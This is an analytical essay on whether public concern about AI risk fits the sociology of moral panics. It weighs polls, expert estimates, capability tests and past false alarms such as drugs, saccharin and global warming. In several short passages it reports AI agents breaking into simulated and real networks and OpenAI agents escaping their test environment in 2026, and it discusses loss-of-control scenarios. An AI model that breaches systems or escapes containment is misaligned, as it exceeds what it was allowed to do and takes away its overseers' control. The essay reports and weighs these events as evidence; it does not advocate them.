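Stuart Hall and colleagues, who studied the British "mugging" panic of 1972–73, argued that this kind of crime was not rising unusually fast. Sociology Twynham's *Stuart Hall Policing the Crisis* (2014) gives their figures for the nearest legal category, assault with intent to rob, which grew by an average of 33.4 per cent a year from 1955 to 1965 but only 14 per cent a year from 1965 to 1972. In *Mugging as a Moral Panic* (1995, first published in 1986), Waddington objected that they had confused rates of change with increments of change.

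Suppose there were 100 such assaults in 1955. Steady growth of 33.4 per cent a year would bring the number to about 1,785 in 1965, an average increase of about 170 a year. Growth of 14 per cent a year would then bring it to about 4,470 in 1972, an average increase of about 380 a year. The average yearly increase would more than double even though the growth rate fell by more than half.

Waddington also objected that Hall and colleagues gave no criterion for judging whether a reaction was proportionate. Even with perfect crime figures, nobody could say how many newspaper reports, or how long a prison sentence, would be proportionate to 4,470 assaults.

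Simon Watney, who wrote about the reaction to AIDS, went further. According to Garland, he held that sociologists who call a reaction excessive are comparing it only with their own representation of reality, not with reality itself. Taken strictly, this view would also rule out saying that a government had neglected an epidemic.

Garland responds by separating empirical questions from moral ones. Evidence can come close to settling how many assaults took place, or even how large a risk is, but not how wicked an act is, and sociologists have no special authority on that question. Critcher reports that Cohen similarly conceded that nobody can calibrate the emotional power of a child's violent death. Garland also notes that sociologists rarely call a concern a panic when they share it. Several specialists declined to call the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001 a panic, partly because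 nobody knew how likely further attacks were, but mainly, he thinks, out of respect for the victims.

In *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic*, Goode and Ben-Yehuda distinguish material threats from moral ones. Human extinction would be a material harm, so the dispute over how likely AI is to cause it should be mainly empirical. But it is a moral question how much people should give up today to reduce a small chance of extinction.

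Goode accuses the critics of contradicting themselves. They argue that concern and harm have no common scale, but also that fear of LSD in the 1960s was a rational response to a real danger. Without a common scale, nobody can call the fear rational either. This is a good reply to anyone who holds both views, but it doesn't answer a critic who holds only the first.

Goode's comparison of LSD with alcohol is a better answer to that critic, because it compares the harm the two drugs do and, separately, the outrage they provoke. If one drug does less damage than the other but provokes far more outrage, the reactions are not in proportion to the harms. But the comparison doesn't show whether Americans feared LSD too much or alcohol too little.

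### A danger with no past cases

Comparisons of this kind depend on records of past harm, and no AI system has caused human extinction. That record is weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose an alarmed forecaster puts the chance of extinction at 1 per cent a year and a sceptic puts it at 0.01 per cent. If an observer starts out giving each forecaster a 50 per cent chance of being right, each year without a disaster should shift those odds only slightly.

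| Years without a disaster | Chance of this if the alarmed forecaster is right | Chance of this if the sceptic is right | Observer's confidence in the sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90.4% | 99.9% | 52% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 99.5% | 62% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 99.0% | 73% |
| 300 | 4.9% | 97.0% | 95% |

Both forecasters expect the first ten years to pass safely, so a safe decade hardly helps the observer choose between them. If the alarmed forecaster meant 1 per cent over the whole century, a safe decade would help even less. The table also uses the same level of danger for every year. The AI systems of 2015 could not have ended civilisation, so their safety record is a poor guide to the danger from much more capable ones.

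Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note that risk analysts usually multiply the size of a loss by its probability. With eight billion people alive, the alarmed forecaster's 1 per cent chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of 80 million lives, and the sceptic's 0.01 per cent chance to 800,000. By this measure, a level of worry that suited the sceptic's estimate would be a hundred times too low for the alarmed forecaster's.

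### What experts estimate

In late 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher gave a 5 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. A separate group, asked about the same outcome resulting from human inability to control AI, gave a median of 10 per cent. A disaster caused by loss of control can't be more likely than an AI disaster of any kind, so the higher figure suggests that many of these estimates are not firmly held.

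Other groups gave lower figures. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions, put it at 0.38 per cent.

Academic papers differ even more. Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. One suggests that AI systems built on language models could reduce the chance of a catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05 per cent. Another argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. Bareis and colleagues object that such numbers make speculation look objective, and that almost none of the papers covers what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment and political conditions.

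This is a fair criticism of the estimates, but a poorly supported estimate can be too low as well as too high. The review also searched just two databases, in September 2024, and Bareis and colleagues acknowledge that much of the debate takes place outside peer-reviewed journals.

These estimates are so far apart that the test for inflated figures has no true figure to compare them with. Comparing AI with other dangers is a little more informative. When YouGov asked Britons in 2023 to choose likely causes of human extinction, far more chose nuclear war or climate change than AI, which gives no sign that fear of AI had crowded out fear of better-documented threats.

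### What AI systems can do

Tests of AI systems provide firmer but less direct evidence than forecasts do. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended network until April. The new test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because the models' safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

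In February 2026, however, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial of 153 novices working in a real biology laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. A trial of this size could miss a modest benefit, and the result may not hold for newer models.

Neither study measures the chance of extinction. The cyber results make one step in a loss-of-control scenario more plausible, because a system acting against its developers would probably need to break into other computers. OpenAI's agents had already broken into computers outside a simulation in July. The biology trial weakens the separate fear that AI would soon let amateurs make biological weapons. Citing only one of the studies could make the overall danger look much larger or smaller than the evidence supports.

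### Jobs and present harms

Fear of job loss is easier to test, because governments count jobs. Borkowska and Jackson (2026), in *From moral panic to pragmatic governance*, argue that early estimates of how much work machines could automate encouraged a simple story that robots would take all the jobs. The best-known estimate, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, put 47 per cent of American jobs at high risk. They were estimating what computers might become able to do, so people who repeated the figure as a forecast of job losses exaggerated it.

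Borkowska and Jackson also cite experiments in which AI made people more productive at routine writing and programming, with the largest gains for the least experienced. They cite international studies forecasting that AI will change more jobs than it eliminates. But most of this evidence dates from 2023 or earlier, and AI has improved a great deal since. And as Borkowska and Jackson point out, higher productivity doesn't guarantee more jobs or better pay.

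In a Pew survey, most Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, so current employment figures can't show that they are wrong. Those figures are a better test of workers' fear that they will soon lose their own job, hours or pay to AI. If few of the workers who fear this lose any of these over the next several years, their fear will look exaggerated.

Concern about present harms is the hardest to dismiss, because people can check individual cases. Borkowska and Jackson, who are critical of AI panic, accept evidence that facial analysis software makes more errors with darker-skinned women and that some hiring software treats groups unequally. It is still unclear how common such harms are. If recorded incidents doubled while the use of AI tripled, the number of incidents per use would fall by a third. Growing concern would then look reasonable if judged by the total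 number of incidents, but excessive if judged by the rate.

### Whether worry rose when the evidence did

General concern in Pew's polls jumped in 2023, after ChatGPT gave people new evidence of what AI could do. Over the next three years AI improved greatly, but general concern hardly moved, and fear of extinction in YouGov's polls dipped before it recovered.

In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts and concluded that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts less so, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who had expected faster progress than most, had predicted that models would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94 per cent by September.

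The test for panic is whether concern grows while the harm does not. Since 2023 the pattern has been closer to the reverse. Overall concern has been stable while evidence of what AI can do has grown, although fear of job loss kept rising. People may have overreacted in 2023 before the evidence caught up with their concern, or they may have been slow to notice how much has changed. Pew's question may also miss part of the change, because a person who was already more concerned than excited can become much more worried without changing their answer.

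But progress doesn't necessarily lead to harm. A model that is unexpectedly good at mathematics may also help doctors, or find security flaws before criminals do. Todd's finding mainly weakens one argument for staying calm, which is that dangerous AI is a long way off. According to one paper in the review by Bareis and colleagues, improvement will slow as AI runs into physical limits and research becomes less productive. That could still happen, but forecasters who expected slow progress have done badly so far. Their errors don't help settle whether people will be able to control very capable systems.

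### "Technopanic"

Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley (2024), in *The AI Technopanic and Its Effects*, make a detailed case that the public debate has become a panic. They accept that AI can pose real threats and that many critics discuss them sensibly. Their complaint is about scare tactics, which they fear will lead governments to adopt strict rules and lose the benefits of new technology. They list four signs of a technopanic:

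- quasi-religious language about godlike machines or the end times
- repeated references to films such as *The Terminator*, followed by sympathy for violence or uprisings
- calls for sweeping controls
- silence about what those controls would cost

Their examples include a 2023 *Time* essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, argued that governments should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke an international ban on training large AI systems.

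The fourth sign is a useful test, because someone who ignores a remedy's drawbacks hasn't weighed them against the danger. The others are less useful. A person can express a correct warning in religious language, and sweeping controls are excessive only if the danger is too small to justify them, which is the point in dispute. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues define a technopanic as an intense response to a technology, so a response could meet their definition without being disproportionate.

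Weiss-Blatt and colleagues also claim that existential risk gets most of the attention while other risks are downplayed. But Allaham and colleagues found that, in news coverage as a whole, few of the articles that described negative effects of AI mentioned existential risk. The claim may be truer of magazine covers and opinion columns, from which Weiss-Blatt and colleagues take many of their examples.

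Borkowska and Jackson go further and call fears of human extinction "clearly exaggerated". They give no probability of extinction, no measure of public fear and no comparison between the two. Their sentence ends with three citations, one of them to a 2017 work by Max Tegmark, who has since warned of extinction. The citations may be meant to support only their claim, in the rest of the sentence, that such fears draw attention to wider problems, but then the claim of exaggeration has no support.

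Their table contrasting panic with pragmatism doesn't measure exaggeration either. It lists biased facial recognition as panic when people only describe the problem, and as a legitimate challenge when they also propose a solution. By that standard, reporting a new disease before anyone had found a treatment would count as panic.

Borkowska and Jackson have a stronger argument about priorities. Regulators can measure biased decisions, require audits and check whether the results improve, while nobody knows how to do the same for the risk of extinction. This may be a good reason to spend more time on present harms, but it doesn't show that extinction is unlikely. And if the danger is too speculative to measure, nobody can tell how far people exaggerate it.

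### The case that people worry too little

Other writers think the public is not alarmed enough. Tegmark argued this in *Time* in 2023, in an essay named after *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people refuse to take an approaching comet seriously. The polls give this view some support. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance of extinction or something comparable at 5 per cent, yet almost no Americans name AI when Gallup asks for the country's most important problem. But Gallup asks about the country's problems today, and the researchers' estimate may be far too high.

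Sociologists use the word "denial" for a reaction that is too weak. Garland describes three forms that Cohen identified, in which people say that nothing happened, that what happened isn't what it seems, or that it wasn't really bad. After OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment in July 2026, someone could have called the event an ordinary security failure, or pointed out that it did little lasting damage. Either response could be denial or a sober assessment. One would need to know how dangerous the escape was to tell which, or to call the alarm about it a panic.

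## How reliable the classification is

An indicator is of little use if two careful people interpret it differently, or if they agree but turn out to be wrong. Past alarms give some idea of how often each happens.

### Would two coders agree?

Suppose two sociologists read the files on ten past alarms and label each one a passing panic or a lasting concern. They give the same label to seven. But if each of them calls half of the alarms panics, they would agree on about five just by guessing. Kappa, the measure of agreement that allows for chance, is therefore rather low:

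(7 − 5) / (10 − 5) = 0.4.

The agreement score is Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, not the Stanley Cohen who studied the mods and rockers. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Ten alarms are too few to estimate the score precisely. The 95 per cent margin of error is about plus or minus 0.57, so the true score could be close to zero or close to one. With 100 alarms and the same rate of agreement, the margin would shrink to about 0.18.

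The mix of cases also affects kappa. If both sociologists classify 90 per cent of alarms as panics, they would agree by chance 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Actual agreement of 90 per cent would then give a kappa of only 0.44. This is a practical problem, since most episodes in the moral panic literature are there because somebody has already called them panics.

Experts disagree about particular cases. *The Idea of Moral Panic*, by David, Rohloff and colleagues, sets out ten disputes among researchers forty years after the concept appeared, but does not measure how often researchers agree on a case. One dispute concerns the anger at bankers after the 2008 financial crisis. Chris Jenks counts bankers among the new folk devils, and Stanley Cohen thinks corporate criminals have joined the usual ones. Critcher replies that bankers are too embedded in the existing order for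 anyone to cast them as folk devils for long.

Critcher wants to reserve the term "moral panic" for cases in which elites scapegoat outsiders and underdogs, so more data on bankers would not settle whether hostility toward them counts as one. Hostility toward AI executives could hardly become a moral panic under his definition, however intense it grew, but it could under Cohen's.

Coders can also disagree because the indicators conflict. David and colleagues describe Ragnar Lundström's comparison of how British and Swedish newspapers covered benefit fraud. The Swedish coverage came in waves but concentrated on failings of the welfare system. The British coverage was steady and fairly low but gave lurid accounts of individual cheats. A coder who relied on volatility would find the panic in Sweden, and one who looked for folk devils would find it in Britain.

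Even a single criterion can be too vague to apply. In a 1998 study of ritual child abuse, Jeffrey Victor defined a moral panic partly by increased concern and hostility in a "significant segment of society". Hier objects that Victor never says how large the segment must be, or when shared beliefs turn into collective action.

Polls on AI show how much the classification depends on what counts as a significant segment of society. In 2026, 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI, 18 per cent were very concerned that it would end the human race, and fewer than one in 200 gave an answer close to AI when Gallup asked in July for the country's most important problem. A coder could call the first of these groups significant, the first two, or none of them. Agreeing beforehand on a threshold, such as a quarter of all adults, would raise kappa, the measure of agreement between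 coders, but it would not make the verdict more accurate, because nothing in the theory favours a quarter over a tenth.

### Four past alarms

The American alarm about drugs in the late 1980s is the best documented case that sociologists regard as a panic. Goode and Ben-Yehuda (1994), in *The American Drug Panic of the 1980s*, trace it through polls by *The New York Times* and CBS News. In April 1986, 2 per cent of Americans named drugs as the country's most important problem. The share reached 64 per cent in September 1989, then fell to 38 per cent by November and 10 per cent by August 1990. Politicians lost interest more slowly. By 1993 the White House drug office had 24 staff, down from 146 under the previous president.

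Concern also moved in the opposite direction to drug use. In the 1970s use rose to a record high while drugs dropped out of Gallup's list of the most important problems, and in the 1980s use fell while concern rose sharply. However, crack, a potent form of cocaine, was a new danger that began to spread through some city neighbourhoods in 1985.

A strict coder could reasonably classify the American drug scare of the 1980s as a lasting concern, even though it is the standard example of a panic. Its floor ratio, which compares attention a year or two after the peak with attention before the rise, is 3 in polls and nearly 4 in magazine coverage. In three Gallup polls in 1985, an average of just under 4 per cent named drugs. A table published by the Bureau of Justice Statistics, an American government agency, gives 11 per cent for March 1991, 18 months after the peak, and the share did not settle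 below its 1985 average until 2002. Magazines published 128 articles on a set of drug topics in 1990, compared with a yearly average of 33 between 1979 and 1984.

Persistence (the later level divided by the peak) also depends on which poll supplies the peak. The Bureau of Justice Statistics table has only one poll for 1989, from May, when 27 per cent named drugs. Using that figure gives a persistence of 0.41, while using the 63 per cent that Gallup found in September gives 0.17.

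The choice of survey question also affects the classification. Gallup found that an average of 1 per cent of Americans had named drugs as the most important problem since 2007, yet 65 per cent called the country's drug problem extremely or very serious in 2016. People who name one problem usually leave out others, and Goode and Ben-Yehuda note that a recession and the Gulf crisis overtook drugs as public concerns in the early 1990s. The fall in the share of people naming drugs is therefore weak evidence that Americans had decided drugs were harmless.

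The British scare over satanic ritual abuse, which was apparently baseless, is harder to score. Garland gives no polls or counts of news reports for it, so we can't calculate a ratio. Its obvious folk devils and extreme claims correctly point to a panic. But Garland wrote in 2008 that some people were still in prison because of the scare, so a coder who took lasting official punishment as a sign of real danger would have badly misjudged the case.

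Global warming shows the opposite mistake. Goode and Ben-Yehuda cite a 1992 article by Ungar, who found that in the late 1980s global warming went in less than a year from a "celebrity" problem to one that aroused little concern. Officials then rarely mentioned it. Goode and Ben-Yehuda call this an even more extreme case of lost status than drugs. A coder who judged by how fast attention collapsed would have classified global warming as a passing panic, but the danger was real and the concern came back. By 2023, 38 per cent of Britons chose climate change as one of the most likely causes of human extinction.

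The fourth alarm concerned the artificial sweetener saccharin. As Hansen and Tickner explain in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, researchers found that it caused bladder cancer in rats, and in 1977 the United States required a warning label. Scientists now generally agree that it does not do this in humans, and the authorities have dropped the label. Hansen and Tickner still think the decision was justified at the time, because nobody could have known that the mechanism in rats was irrelevant to people.

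| Alarm | Readings that suggest a panic | Readings that suggest a lasting concern | What people learned later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in the United States | Salience rose and collapsed; concern grew as use fell | Attention stayed at three to four times its old level | A real problem, but most users did not become addicts |
| Satanic ritual abuse | Folk devils, extreme claims | Long prison sentences | No foundation |
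| Global warming, late 1980s | Attention collapsed within a year | Scientific source, no folk devil | A real danger; concern returned |
| Saccharin | None obvious | Scientific source, no folk devil, duties placed on companies | A false alarm |

In each of the four cases, at least one indicator would have misled a coder. For global warming and saccharin, the overall verdict could easily have been wrong. A scientific source and the lack of a folk devil could have corrected the mistake about global warming, but the same two readings would have caused the mistake about saccharin. Four alarms are far too few to give an error rate, and they were chosen because their outcomes are instructive, so they probably make the indicators look worse than a random sample would.

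### How many false alarms were false?

*Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007) covers 88 cases that someone had described as over-regulation of a harmless or minor risk. The researchers checked each case against scientific reviews. They counted it as a false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected danger and later evidence had shown with high confidence that the danger did not exist. Only four of the 88 cases met both conditions.

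Hansen and Tickner list all 88 with their categories, which add up as follows.

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 |
| Critics had looked at only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing the risk would create another one | 6 |
| False alarm | 4 |

The four false alarms were saccharin, the swine flu programme of 1976, the American decision to plant extra corn in 1971 for fear of a crop disease, and the reluctance to approve irradiated food. The 28 real risks include the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming and acid rain. A federal research programme reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged sensitive spruce and fir forests in the eastern United States, although two of the books that the review examined had dismissed it as little or no threat to American forests.

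The figure of four is easy to misread because it leaves out groundless fears on which no regulator acted. For example, many British parents refused the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because they feared it caused autism. Large studies found no link. Health agencies kept recommending the vaccine, so the case falls into the "no regulation" category, though someone studying public fear would surely count it as a false alarm.

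The 32 unsettled cases create even more doubt. If half of them proved harmless, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 20. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objects to how the review identified real risks. He argues that the review sometimes treated disputed statistical associations as proven causes and deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values. Under such criteria, an unknown risk can be counted as "real", which would help explain why the review found so few false alarms. Hansen and Tickner concede that other researchers might sort the cases differently, but they are confident that genuine false alarms would remain rare.

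Cox's objection weakens the claim that false alarms are rare. It does less to defend the original lists of alleged false alarms, because they included acid rain and the ozone layer. The review is good evidence that people who call something a false alarm are often mistaken.

Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms* reviews a book of the same name by Allan Mazur of Syracuse University, which tests some of the indicators directly on a different collection of cases. Mazur examined 31 public controversies about health and technology from 1948 to 1971 and, with some thirty years of hindsight, judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 mistaken. Warnings that reached the news through ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were true more often than those from government officials or campaign groups. Warnings were also more likely to be true if they appeared when the news was not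 already full of other health threats.

Mazur found no apparent relation between the truth of a warning and the amount or character of its coverage. Warnings that sources or journalists had hyped were no more or less likely to be valid than the rest. This suggests that lurid headlines don't help in judging a danger, although a modest effect might not show up in 31 cases.

Who first raised the alarm seems a more useful clue, but it is hardly decisive. Rachel Carson, whose book *Silent Spring* warned about the pesticide DDT, wrote as a journalist and citizen, soon after other public scares about health. By Mazur's two signs, her warning should have been doubtful, but Hansen and Tickner class the danger from DDT as real.

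### How cases get into the record

Researchers usually choose a case after they know how it ended, which can make an indicator look much more reliable than it is. Suppose 90 per cent of passing panics begin with a surge in news coverage. A researcher who studies only panics will see the surge nearly every time and may take it for a reliable sign of one. But if 80 per cent of lasting concerns also begin with a surge, it barely helps to distinguish the two.

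The moral panic literature is vulnerable to biased case selection, and the sociologist Alan Hunt, a critic of the whole approach, accuses it of this bias. Critcher found that studies had concentrated on seven subjects, including drugs, street crime and child abuse, while apparently obvious panics about social security had attracted little interest. He also mentions cases, such as rape and internet pornography, in which many of the necessary elements were present but no panic followed. Such cases are needed to estimate how often the elements occur without a panic following.

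Mazur avoided some of this by taking his 31 cases from a list that an earlier researcher had published in 1977, before the truth about many of them was clear. But that list contains only warnings that became public controversies, so it omits warnings that nobody heeded, some of which were correct. Case collections can also be one-sided. The first volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, the European series in which Hansen and Tickner's chapter appears, dealt only with real dangers that authorities had neglected. According to Hansen and Tickner, its editors invited industry to submit cases of unnecessary precaution but received no suitable examples.

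Analysts' sympathies also influence which cases they choose. Garland describes the founders of moral panic research as young sociologists of the 1960s who were often culturally closer to the drug users and delinquents they studied than to the police. They tended to respond to alarm by saying that nobody was getting hurt. By the 1980s Jock Young, one of the founders, was leading a group of left-wing criminologists who urged their colleagues to "take crime seriously". Recorded crime had risen by then, so evidence as well as sympathy may have changed his mind.

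Philip Jenkins had spent a decade arguing that various menaces were vastly overblown when he set out to debunk the alarm about child pornography online. He came to share that alarm after investigating what was on the internet. If he had scored only newspaper reports and political speeches, he would have studied only the reaction and probably had no reason to doubt his first opinion. His example also shows that an analyst can inquire honestly despite having sympathies.

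Specialists sometimes avoid calling a reaction a panic until the label is no longer offensive. Jenkins and other specialists declined to apply it to the reaction to the attacks of 11 September 2001, although they noted that the reaction fitted the model in most respects. Garland reports that by 2008 books and articles were using the label, which had become easier once people were calmer and less afraid.

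People who classify the concern about AI have their own sympathies and can find past cases to support either side. They can cite saccharin and swine flu if they think the fear is overblown, or the ozone layer and global warming if they share it. A fairer test would draw past alarms at random from a list compiled without regard to outcome, and show coders only what was public up to a certain date. Hiding the outcome of famous cases would be difficult, since most sociologists already know that the mods and rockers faded away.

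### Adding the indicators together

Since each indicator can mislead, it seems sensible to combine several. One way is to give each reading a likelihood ratio, which is its frequency in passing panics divided by its frequency in lasting concerns. For example, if coverage collapses after 60 per cent of passing panics and 20 per cent of lasting concerns, a collapse has a ratio of 3.

Take an invented alarm that an observer thinks is equally likely to be either, so the odds are 1 to 1. Coverage collapses (ratio 3), worry in the polls falls (ratio 2) and the public has settled on a folk devil (ratio 2). If the three readings are independent, the observer can multiply them:

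1 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 12.

The odds are now 12 to 1 that the alarm is a passing panic, a probability of about 92 per cent. But suppose worry fell only because people were no longer seeing the headlines. The polls then repeat what the coverage has already shown and should not count again:

1 × 3 × 2 = 6.

At odds of 6 to 1, the probability is about 86 per cent. The observer's chance of being wrong is 1 in 7, almost double the 1 in 13 at odds of 12 to 1. Most real cases probably lie between the two. If the fall in the polls adds a little information beyond the coverage, with a ratio of 1.3 instead of 2, the odds are 7.8 to 1.

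Press coverage and polls clearly overlapped as indicators in the American drug panic. Fan (1996), in *News media framing sets public opinion that drugs is the country's most important problem*, examined the years from 1985 to 1994, when the share of poll respondents naming drugs as the country's most important problem ranged from under 5 to over 60 per cent. Changes in how far the press described drugs as a crisis could statistically account for the changes in the polls. In September 1989, at the height of the panic, half of Americans said they were following news about the war on drugs very closely (Pew Research Center, 1989).

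Newspapers may not have caused all of the worry. Gallup took its record reading shortly after President Bush outlined his drug strategy in a televised address, which would have produced both headlines and worry. Whether coverage drives the polls, the polls drive coverage, or a speech drives both, coverage and poll results will tend to rise and fall together, so treating them as separate evidence exaggerates how much is known.

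The problem should be worst when people cannot check a danger for themselves. David and colleagues discuss research on British attitudes to asylum seekers, which suggests that newspapers influence how people see subjects they have little direct experience of, though readers may also choose newspapers that already share their views. Nobody has direct experience of human extinction, but workers can notice whether their employer is replacing colleagues with software, so a poll about jobs probably provides more information beyond the news coverage than a poll about extinction does.

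Other indicators can also overlap with coverage. If a coder identifies the folk devil by reading the same newspapers, even the 6 to 1 figure is too high. Police records of threats would be better evidence. Government action may not be independent of coverage either. David and colleagues argue that British politicians often respond to what newspapers present as public opinion, whether or not the public holds it. A new law could then be a response to the same headlines.

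The ratios are the weakest part of the calculation. Estimating them would require a good number of fairly chosen past alarms with known outcomes, and no such collection seems to exist for moral panics. Judging by Mazur's cases, hyped coverage has a ratio of about 1 as an indicator of whether a danger is real, so it doesn't change the odds. The result also depends on the starting odds. Based on Mazur's cases, these would be 18 to 13 in favour of a valid warning, but there is little reason to think that AI resembles a typical health scare of the 1950s.

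### Four verdicts on AI

The classification also depends on the date. The next table shows what an observer could have seen of the concern about AI at four dates, and what they might reasonably have concluded at each.

| Date | Coverage | Polls | Officials | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2019 | Rising for a decade; more articles on ethics | Single polls: 44% worried about human survival (2015), 82% wanted careful management (2018) | Very few laws | A specialists' concern, no panic |
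| Mid-2023 | Monthly articles up from 132 to 842; more words of danger | 55% worried about human survival, up from 44%; 46% concerned about extinction in a separate poll | Proposals, few decisions | Possibly a panic |
| Early 2025 | OpenAI had largely left television news by April 2024; newspaper coverage of AI risk still growing | Concern about extinction down from 46% to 37%; general concern steady at 51% | Biden's order revoked; summit renamed | A fading panic, at least about extinction |
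| End of 2026 | New surges in 2025 and 2026 | Concern about extinction back to 45%; general concern at 52% | Frontier laws in three states; EU begins enforcement | A lasting concern of low salience |

Over seven years, the classification changes from no panic to possible panic, then to fading panic, then to lasting concern. These changes follow from coverage, polls and official decisions, which measure the reaction to the danger, and none of them required a new estimate of the danger itself.

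An observer in 2019 had almost no evidence to use, because nobody had yet repeated the same poll question often enough to show a trend. Low public attention could also have meant that only specialists had noticed the danger, as happened with the refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer.

The steep rise in coverage of AI risk by mid-2023 could have been the start of a panic or of a lasting concern. It was too early to tell which, because that depended on whether coverage later fell. The best reason to doubt that it was a panic was the lack of an obvious folk devil, a group blamed for the threat.

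The indicators were most misleading in early 2025. An observer who treated the falling fear of extinction and the changes in official policy as independent evidence would have become very confident that the panic was over. But the change of government and the growing interest in investment were probably common causes of some of these changes. Answers to Pew's question about general concern suggested the opposite, and there was hardly any trend yet to judge for job loss.

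The situation resembled that of global warming around 1990, when attention had collapsed but the problem remained. This suggests that a fall in attention was poor evidence of whether the risk was real, not that AI is as dangerous as global warming.

The classification at the end of 2026 rests on more data than the others, but it is no more final. General concern has stayed high long enough to count as lasting. The fear of extinction cannot yet be counted as lasting, because the latest surge began only in the summer, and the drug panic showed how quickly a peak can pass. If the AI surge peaked in September 2026, its persistence will depend on coverage from October 2027 to September 2028, so nobody can calculate it until that period ends.
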